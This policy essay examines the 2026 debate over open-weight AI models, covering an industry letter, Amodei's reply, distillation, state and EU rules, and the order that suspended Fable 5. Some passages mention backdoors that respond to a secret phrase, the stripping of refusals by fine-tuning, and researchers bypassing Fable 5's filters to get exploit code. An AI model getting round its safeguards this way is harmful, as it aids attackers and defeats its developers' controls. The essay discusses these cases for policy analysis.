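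The letter begins with the programmers of the 1980s who shared their code when most companies kept theirs secret. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories say it showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) draws on the same history. Mike Masnick (2026), founder of the technology blog Techdirt, adds that open-source communities have tended to fix flaws faster than companies that rely on secrecy.

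The comparison partly holds, because anyone with the weights can test a model for as long as they like and publish the results without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. A researcher who studies a hosted model depends on the provider, which can change the model during the study or close the researcher's account.

But people can't read weights as they read code. A programmer who inspects open-source software may find a missing password check, but nobody can predict from a model's billions of weights how it will respond to an unusual request. Researchers have partial methods for interpreting weights, but they still learn about models mostly by testing them. Even the letter's signatories say only that outsiders can "examine their behavior". Thousands of testers could therefore miss a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase. Most developers of open-weight models also withhold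 the training data, so in this respect the weights resemble a finished program more than its source code.

Repairing an AI model also differs from repairing other software. A software fix is often a few lines long, and other programmers can check it. To fix a model, its developer usually has to train it further and then test it again, and the extra training may cause other problems.

The developer can't force anyone to install the new version, but the same is true of open-source software, as the OpenClaw project found. It matters more who suffers if people don't install it. The owner of a server with a security flaw is the likely victim, so she has a good reason to update, but a criminal whose model helps him write attack software doesn't want a version that refuses. The comparison with software therefore works fairly well for prompt injection, which mainly endangers a model's own users,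 and badly for misuse.

### Amodei's reply

In the post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models wouldn't stop attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wrote that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but that this had never been the goal. He asked for three other measures.

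The first is to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. More computing power generally produces better models, and China can make only a limited number of chips, so Amodei thinks China can't overtake the United States without American chips.

The second is a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers partly make up for the chips they lack. Amodei says distillation can't put them ahead but can bring them within a few months of the leading American developers.

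The third is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt. Amodei says testing should determine whether open models are more dangerous, and that it would have to be global, so China would need to take part.

Amodei rejects the letter's claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and gives the example of biology, where defences are slow. That example is strong, but the evidence on hacking is more mixed, since open models have helped both attackers and defenders.

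Amodei was answering a stronger claim than the signatories made, since they never used the word "necessarily", and they were arguing against a prohibition he doesn't support. Their disagreement is about timing. Amodei wants developers of powerful models to provide evidence of safety before release, while the signatories want protections to follow evidence of harm.

### Whether Amodei's measures would weaken open models

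Masnick replied in Techdirt that Anthropic opposes a ban but wants to remove the conditions that make good open models possible. He grants that the chip controls predate this dispute and aren't aimed at a business model, and that the tests would apply to Claude too. He objects mainly to the crackdown on distillation. He argues that if tests catch dangerous abilities, it doesn't matter how a model acquired them, so the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also worries that compulsory tests could turn into paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

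The best reply to Masnick is that he considers only the danger from misuse. Amodei is more afraid that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, perhaps in secret and for its own army. A test before public release wouldn't catch such a model, but the crackdown on distillation might delay it.

This reply works only if distillation contributes a lot to Chinese progress. Masnick's objection depends on the same assumption, because if Chinese developers could do nearly as well without distillation, a crackdown would do little harm to open models. Yet he doubts the claim that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been available for only a short time. If American developers blocked most distillation and Chinese models kept improving at the same rate, that would show that both men had overestimated distillation's importance.

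Masnick is right that the chip and distillation measures would hold back Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open-weight models. But Airbnb could still use the copy of Qwen it already has, and Meta could still distil small open models from its own large ones. The measures are much narrower than a ban, although Anthropic would still gain from weaker Chinese competition.

The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. When a government order took the company's models offline in June, it objected that similar abilities were widely available elsewhere, which is also a common argument against restricting open models. The article acknowledges that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, which isn't the same as publishing the weights. It calls this position coherent but "extremely convenient".

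### Who signed and what they sell

The list of signatories grew so fast that reports of its length conflict. The original document has 25 names. Gupta, in *Nvidia Rallied the Industry Behind Open Weights. Then OpenAI Joined Anyway*, counted 50 a day later. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend of 25–26 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. PPC Land dates a total of 77 to 24 July, but that was probably the total around the time of Amodei's post. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives "more than 270" as of 3 August. Microsoft later stopped adding names.

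Reports also differ about who organised the letter. Masnick credits Nvidia, Willison credits Microsoft, and Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, credits both.

The table groups some of the signatories by their main business. Several belong in more than one row.

| Main business | Examples | How they gain from open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | More organisations buy hardware to run models |
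| Cloud hosting | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | They can rent out computers for many developers' models |
| Apps and services that use AI | Replit, Perplexity, DoorDash, Uber | Lower costs and less dependence on one supplier |
| Open-weight models | Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection | They stay free to publish |
| Security | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | They can build tools on models that don't refuse security work |
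| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | The startups they fund can build products more cheaply |
| Mostly closed models | OpenAI, Google | Mixed, since open models also compete with their own |

Nvidia has a further reason to support open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, partly by building their own, so people who run open models could eventually become its main customers. Nvidia would also lose potential sales under Amodei's proposal to keep powerful chips out of China. Replit, which sells a tool for building software with AI, needs other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone in the business would welcome this.

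Google, which signed the letter, has a commercial interest in open models. It releases the open-weight Gemma models, and its cloud business offers other companies' open models, including Muse Spark Open.

OpenAI's decision to sign is harder to explain. In March 2025 it had asked the United States and its allies to ban Chinese models that created security risks, and two days before the letter appeared Axios still grouped it with Anthropic as an opponent of open models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, having just had to work closely with the government before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol, feared officials would start deciding which models companies may offer. OpenAI's absence from the letter had also attracted attention. It gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anybody to publish anything, and its criticism of "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" let OpenAI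 keep complaining about distillation.

Anthropic has the most obvious reason not to sign the letter, because it sells only closed models and cheap open ones could reduce its profits as it prepares to go public. The investor Bill Gurley attributed its refusal to this conflict, according to The Next Web. But OpenAI signed despite facing the same threat. Refusing brought Anthropic several days of bad publicity that it could have avoided by signing. It may have refused out of conviction, or because it thought it had more to lose.

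A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Nvidia would profit from the belief that defenders need open models even if the belief were wrong, so the evidence has to come from cases such as Hugging Face's. Anthropic would profit from the belief that nobody can take back published weights, but its opponents concede this in their letter. Such admissions deserve extra weight because they don't help the people who make them, and Amodei made one too when he said that a ban would protect American companies without stopping attackers. The number of signatories proves little about safety, since many of the 270 gain from open models in the same few ways.

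In early August the Trump administration told developers it wouldn't put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to Reuters (2026). Amodei had wanted the opposite. The decision also went further than the letter, whose signatories had praised open models for allowing "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". The letter may have influenced the decision, but officials had already stopped several proposals against Chinese open models in 2025, and the White House was defending open weights in general before the announcement.

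### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, the day of Amodei's post, Nvidia launched a group to build and share open tools for AI security. The Next Web reported 37 members. A later version of Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 100 companies and organisations, all as "inaugural partners". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing at the launch, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. They and Meta are also missing from the longer list. OpenAI and Google signed the letter supporting open weights but did not join this group, which also promotes them.

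The alliance's members are contributing mostly ordinary software. Nvidia offers a framework that makes agents easier to test and audit, along with open models and data. Hewlett Packard Enterprise works on a system for verifying an agent's identity, and Hugging Face offers a file format that lets people load a model's weights without running hidden code. Programmers can read and repair these tools, so the comparison with open-source software fits them better than it fits model weights.

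The alliance also wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". This is framing in Entman's sense, because a model can be both an asset and a liability. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* notes that attackers can use the same models without refusals. It adds that running a powerful model takes chips and skills that Hugging Face has but most companies' security teams lack. A small hospital under attack would probably still have to call a specialist.

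### Meta's changing position

Meta signed the letter on the first day. Its own views on openness have changed several times since 2024, along with its products.

In July 2024, when Meta was giving away its best Llama models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). He also argued that keeping models closed wouldn't protect them, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies couldn't stop it from stealing their weights. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told TIME that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg feared that only large companies and America's rivals would have the best models, while Miotti wanted to keep dangerous models away from those rivals.

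Llama 4 got a poor reception in 2025, which Reuters says forced Meta to change its strategy. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta spent heavily on a new research team and released the team's first model, Muse Spark, as a closed product in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier approach.

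In August Zuckerberg again argued for openness in a 6,500-word essay, published alongside the small open model Muse Glimmer. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model, and opposed restricting foreign open models. Zuckerberg also asked Washington to ease restrictions on training data that he said put American developers at a disadvantage. Easing them would help Meta train closed models as well as open ones.

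Meta kept its promise in October, but by then it had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. The licence for Muse Spark Open also has some commercial restrictions, unlike the one for Glimmer. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

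Meta's practice is now closer to that of OpenAI and Google, which sell their best models and give away weaker ones. The change may reflect an increase in danger, since the models of 2026 are much better at hacking than Llama was. It also suits a company that wants to earn back the large sum it spent on a model. But if Zuckerberg was right in 2024 that China could steal closed weights anyway, keeping Muse Wonder closed gives little protection against China unless Meta's security has greatly improved. Meta hasn't published any performance data for the model, so outsiders can't judge whether its abilities justify keeping it closed.

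## Rules that apply to everyone but burden open developers more

Amodei wants open and closed models to face the same compulsory tests, and most laws on powerful AI models also apply to both, but the same rule can burden some developers more than others. A fixed cost hurts small firms more than large ones, whether their models are open or closed. Open developers of any size are also hurt by a duty to control every copy of a model, because they give up that control when they publish the weights. Such a duty favours closed products even if the law doesn't mention openness.

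### Five common duties

| Duty | Hosted provider | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | At some cost | At some cost, usually more |
| Monitor use | At some cost | Only in part |
| Shut the model down | Easily | Only in part, or not at all if every copy counts |
| Pay for harm that others do with it | At a cost it can partly control | At a cost it can hardly predict |
| Hold a licence | At some cost | Depends on the conditions |

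An open developer has more to test before release than a hosted provider does. A hosted provider can examine the product that customers will use, including its filters. Tse and colleagues recommend that open developers also measure what a skilled team could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them, editing them or merging them with another model. Testing before release also matters more for open developers, because they can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

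A developer can only partly monitor how people use its open model. It can watch the version it hosts, look through the altered copies people post on public sites, and learn from abuse of similar hosted models. It can't see what happens on private computers, so it could obey a law requiring it to report the misuse it discovers, but not one requiring it to log every request.

How much a duty to shut a model down burdens open developers also depends on its wording. An open developer can shut the model down on its own servers, but not on anyone else's.

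Liability differs from other rules because it makes developers pay for harm after it happens instead of telling them what to do beforehand. A hosted provider can turn away suspicious customers and charge the others enough to cover the risk. An open developer earns nothing from most downloads and doesn't know who made them. It can protect itself by testing carefully if courts require only reasonable care, but if it must pay for any harm regardless of care, one criminal's misuse of its model could bankrupt it. According to Munis (2026), the leading closed developers backed opposing liability bills in Illinois in April 2026, with OpenAI supporting one that would shield developers from some claims. Such a shield would be worth even more to an open developer.

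How hard a licence is for open developers to obtain depends on its conditions. They can apply like anyone else if the licence requires passing a test, but none can qualify if it requires the ability to trace users or recall the model.

### A high price and an impossible demand

Two invented examples show why these burdens need different remedies.

Suppose a law requires every developer to buy an audit that costs $2 million. The audit would take 0.004% of revenue at a firm with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% at a firm with $20 million, which might otherwise have paid for several engineers. The burden on the small firm is the same whether or not it publishes its weights. A government could solve the problem by exempting small firms or paying for their audits.

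A law might require developers to disable every copy of a model within 24 hours of an official order. A hosted provider that runs its model in six data centres could switch it off in an afternoon and lose little beyond some sales. An open developer whose equally capable model has been downloaded 400,000 times could close its own service and ask Hugging Face to delete the files, but no amount of money would let it disable a copy on a laptop in Brazil. The only way for open developers to obey such a law would be never to publish the weights.

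Legislatures usually protect small firms with thresholds. A law may cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, or only companies above a certain revenue. A university that releases a modest model is then exempt from both the audit and the shutdown order.

The protection ends when an open developer catches up with the leaders. Its training runs pass the computing threshold and, if it succeeds commercially, its revenue passes the revenue threshold. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes this as a "regulatory cliff". An open developer that has passed both thresholds can probably afford the audit, but it still cannot disable every copy of its model.

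### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. In *Governance of superintelligence*, posted that month, OpenAI's leaders said that companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should not need licences or audits. Small open developers would therefore have been exempt. An open developer that reached the threshold would have needed a licence, but revoking it would not have affected copies of the model already published.

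Microsoft's *Governing AI*, also from May 2023, went further and proposed licences both for powerful models and for the data centres that run them. A model that may run only in a licensed data centre can't be open in any useful sense, since nobody could lawfully run it at home. Three years later, Microsoft helped lead the open letter in favour of open weights.

According to AI Frontiers, members of both parties have repeatedly proposed a licensing system under which only low-risk frontier models could be licensed for open release. The companies asked for licensing too, but this isn't regulatory capture because Congress never adopted it.

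### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is the best-known bill with a shutdown requirement. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, hire an auditor every year and be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

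Open developers objected that they couldn't shut down other people's copies. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, narrowed the shutdown duty in the final text to copies "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights could have complied by switching off its own servers.

The duty of care was a bigger problem for open developers. If an outsider spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model, the bill treated the result as a derivative of the original, and the original developer still had to take reasonable care that it didn't cause a disaster. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so an open developer would have needed to show that its model was reasonably safe even after a criminal had altered it. It could have done this for a model with no dangerous abilities, but perhaps not for one that could plan a serious cyberattack.

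Both open and closed developers objected to the bill. Meta, then the leading American open developer, said it would discourage open releases. OpenAI, which could easily have met the shutdown duty, also opposed the bill and said Congress should regulate instead. Anthropic first asked the legislature to punish companies after a disaster instead of policing their precautions beforehand. After legislators amended the bill in that direction, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The shutdown duty came from a legislator working with AI safety groups, and there is no sign that a closed developer asked for it.

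Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require developers to build in a shutdown capability or undergo audits.

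SB 53 is much easier on open developers. It requires large companies to explain how they protect "unreleased" weights, so companies may still publish their weights. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere, which is a simple version of the marginal risk test.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed it, then in August 2026 asked the state to strengthen it, after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are duties an open developer can meet.

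CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This fits the prediction that large companies prefer rules they already follow. The outcome also helped open developers, because the strictest bills would have been hardest on them.

### The European exemption and its limit

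Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It is exempt from both requirements if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open-source licence. It still has to follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that an open-source product loses its exemptions if its maker charges for it.

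A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's and applies regardless of the developer's revenue. Unless the developer persuades the European Commission that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests, it must evaluate the model, attack it in tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

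An open developer can do most of this before release. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act lets that duty end on publication. The code also deals sensibly with monitoring. Özcan and colleagues explain that it encourages open developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use their models. Tse and colleagues point out that a company becomes responsible for the new version if it changes an open model enough to significantly alter its abilities or risks, so the original developer doesn't have to answer for those changes.

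Makers of open products, including Mistral, had lobbied for more than the final Act gave them, which was an exemption for ordinary models but not for the most powerful ones. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Mistral later committed to the code. Meta publicly refused to sign it.

Qiu and colleagues used game theory to study how such an exemption affects a developer's decision to open a model. In their game, a regulator sets a minimum degree of openness, θ, between 0 and 1. A developer that falls short pays a penalty, p, which stands for the cost of the rules that open models escape. The developer chooses how open to be, and a specialist company then decides how much to spend on improving the model for a particular job. The two share the revenue. The developer meets the standard only if

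p ≥ θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

where δ is the developer's share of the revenue if the model stays closed, α₀ is the model's performance at first, α₁ is its performance after the specialist's work, ε is the benefit to the developer's reputation from being open, and c is the cost of hosting the model. If nothing else changes, a standard that is twice as strict needs a penalty twice as large.

If the regulator demands a lot of openness but sets a small penalty, the developer pays the penalty and the model becomes no more open. If the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can make both the developer and the specialist richer, because the specialist improves the product enough to raise their joint revenue. If the model is strong, the developer could have earned a lot by keeping it closed, so the rule can at best move money from the developer to the specialist.

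These results suggest a problem with the European limit. Above 10^25 operations, a developer faces the full rules whether or not it publishes its weights, so publishing no longer reduces its obligations. The Act's incentive to publish therefore ends at about the point where a developer has most to gain from keeping its model closed. That may be the right choice, because the most powerful models can also do the most harm. The game can't settle this because Qiu and colleagues left out safety risks and competition between developers of general models.

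### Two versions of a bill in Massachusetts

In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill on frontier models, a few weeks after Anthropic had endorsed a stricter version. According to Axios, the stricter version included three provisions that the other lacked: independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports on the findings, and penalties that the state attorney general could seek in court.

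The Massachusetts Senate's draft bill, *Senate No. 3178*, resembled SB 53, though it can't be exactly what OpenAI endorsed, because it let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It required developers to publish information about each new model and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. An open developer can do both, though it will probably discover fewer incidents than a hosted provider and so may have less to report.

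The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment of 23 July, added three duties for large developers. They would have to publish a risk report every 180 days, hire an auditor every year to check that they follow the law, and have outsiders evaluate their models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The outsiders would publish their own report and say whether they disagreed with the developer's.

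According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), the Senate passed a bill with the 120-day evaluations, and Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI said the evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and asked for a uniform standard based on the Illinois law. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the yearly Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

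Neither draft requires a developer to recall a model. An open developer can undergo the evaluations, and outsiders can study its models more easily than closed ones. But if an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw four months after release, a provider that hosts its model can repair it before the next report. An open developer can only offer a corrected version, and the old one will still be circulating at later evaluations. The state couldn't use the findings to stop development, so the penalty would be bad publicity.

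The amendment would be harder on closed developers in one respect. The risk reports must cover models that a company uses only internally if they are much more capable than anything it has released. Large closed labs often have such models, while a developer that publishes its best model has none.

The amendment would also require developers to pay evaluators at market rates, whatever the result, unless other funding were available. The attorney general would have to plan for public or pooled funding. Only large developers would be subject to the evaluations, so my invented firm with $20 million in revenue would probably be exempt.

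The provisions haven't become law. They are part of an economic development bill, and the House passed its version without them (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on a final text by early December, and the bill will expire if they don't agree by 5 January.

### Anthropic's federal draft and the FRONTIER Act

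In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main provisions. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine leading developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

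The government could then block a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge, and no other agency could stop a model by itself.

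The draft was based on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* from June. Huxiu reports that the framework covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. By Huxiu's count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently qualify, so most open developers would have no obligations under it.

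The draft also favors open developers, which Anthropic may not have intended. A court order works well against a hosted model because the provider can obey it the same day. Open weights may become dangerous only months after publication, once somebody has fine-tuned them, so it would be hard to prove beforehand that harm was imminent. After publication, a judge could stop the developer and the large hosting companies from distributing the model, but could not recall existing copies. The draft would therefore control open models less effectively than closed ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to use the law against open competitors.

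Safety advocates criticized the draft for other reasons. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers such a weak opening offer a bad sign in itself. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

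The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Hashim considers it much stronger than the draft. It would require independent reviews of the safety of AI companies' technology. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill in September. OpenAI thus accepted outside reviews at the federal level after objecting to frequent ones in Massachusetts. A single federal standard would be cheaper for a national company to follow, whether or not it was stricter. An open developer could undergo such reviews too, but they would do little good unless it passed them before publishing the weights.

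### A startup at the frontier

Different thresholds can produce very different results for the same company. A startup with $20 million in revenue might raise money from investors, spend $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and publish the weights.

| Text | Thresholds | Result for the startup |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Full duties for systemic risk, no open-source exemption |
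| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and a $100 million training cost | Full duties, including a yearly audit |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Basic disclosure and incident reports |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | Exempt |

A computing threshold is a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, but it doesn't account for whether the developer can pay for an audit. A revenue threshold does, but it could exempt a startup whose model could help someone make a pathogen. A better rule would require startups to run the same essential tests as large companies and would pay for those tests with public money. The pooled fund in the Massachusetts amendment could do this if the state extended it to smaller developers.

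### Alternatives to identical duties

One alternative is tiered release, in which developers share a model less widely the more dangerous it is, as in the guidelines Z.ai helped write. Özcan and colleagues favour this approach partly because companies' standards currently differ so much that one may publish a model another would consider too dangerous to release.

Researchers are also trying to train dangerous abilities into separate parts of a model, so that a developer could publish the rest. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only on a small scale so far.

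In a tiered system, someone has to choose each model's tier. A developer may give too much weight to its profits, while a regulator may keep models closed out of caution, since people will blame it for an attack but not for a medicine that nobody developed. AI Frontiers proposes making open release the default, with restrictions only when there is confident evidence of unacceptable risk. This would protect researchers from restrictions based on speculative fears, but evidence about biological weapons might come too late.

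*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes a safe harbour that would protect the leading labs from antitrust penalties if they published capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The labs want this protection because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and they want to work together against security threats and distillation. The regular releases would let companies plan their products around American models instead of Chinese ones.

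The proposal would give closed developers a reason to support openness, but it has risks. Labs that are allowed to discuss security with each other could find it easier to coordinate on prices. A fixed schedule might pressure evaluators to approve a model in time. The proposal also does little for an independent open developer, which usually has no need to cooperate with OpenAI and worries more about being sued.

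A safe harbour from liability would help such a developer more. The law could protect the developer from claims over what strangers do with altered copies if the developer had tested the model with its safeguards removed and published the results. But a victim might then get no compensation, because the criminal who altered the model may have no money or be impossible to find. A compensation fund that developers paid into would reduce this problem. The protection could also discourage developers from doing more than the minimum needed to qualify for it.

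A third approach is to write separate rules for managing the risks of open models. Tse and colleagues took a general safety framework and replaced the measures that depend on control of the model, such as checking customers' identities, with ones that work without it. They judge a release by the model's worst-case abilities, the people who could misuse it, the settings in which it will run, and society's ability to cope with the harm. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable in three years, once hospitals have better defences. Sites that host the model and companies that adapt it would also have duties.

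Open developers can comply with these rules, but regulators would find them hard to enforce. Tse and colleagues want developers to form an overall judgement instead of passing a separate test for each factor, and two honest experts could easily reach different conclusions. Z.ai also has an interest in how strictly people apply the framework. The framework presents the company's own release of GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged access, even though that model has weak safeguards. A regulator would need firmer criteria and an evaluator that the developer didn't control.

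### Whether a lack of control is an excuse

Supporters of identical rules have a strong reply to complaints about unfairness, which is that if a model is dangerous, a developer's inability to control it is a reason for more caution. Regulators wouldn't let a chemical company release a toxic gas just because the company couldn't recover it afterward. An exemption for open developers would also reward companies for giving up control, since a closed developer could escape expensive duties by publishing its weights.

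This is right about models that are dangerous enough. A developer shouldn't publish a model's weights if the model would give serious help to someone making a biological weapon and the developer can't remove that ability. Public safety matters more than giving the developer the same opportunities as its closed competitors. Even AI Frontiers, which argues for openness at the frontier, would accept compulsory outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary.

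But the argument supports limiting danger, not imposing every duty that a closed developer can easily meet. A shutdown duty exists to prevent serious harm. If it blocks the release of an open model that can't do serious harm, it protects nobody. A rule that limited the danger would let an open developer comply by filtering its training data, and would still block the release if filtering failed.

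The same limit should apply to closed models, with realistic assumptions about their safeguards. Evaluators should consider that users may remove an open model's refusals, and that attackers may bypass a hosted model's filters or steal its weights. A hosted model would still often pass when an open model with the same abilities failed, because its provider can detect misuse and respond. That difference would be fair because it would reflect the remaining danger, not the business model a legislator had in mind.

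## When safety claims bring restrictions on the company that makes them

In 2026, the US government excluded Anthropic from military work and forced it to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. Critics of closed developers often say that a reputation for safety wins a company favourable treatment from officials. By that reasoning, Anthropic should have benefited most, because it has cultivated such a reputation more than its large competitors have.

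### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and only vetted organisations could use it.

Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including American hospitals and banks.

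Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence to export something. Officials don't have to consult the public before sending one. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, said they also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global.

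The restrictions' legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its restrictions to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question never receives its weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

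The essay suggests officials might reply that access is as good as a copy, because a foreign lab could train a model on Fable's answers. Anthropic has often warned about this kind of distillation, so its argument against Chinese developers could help justify restricting its own models.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counted as an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

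### The dispute over the danger

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same attack code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

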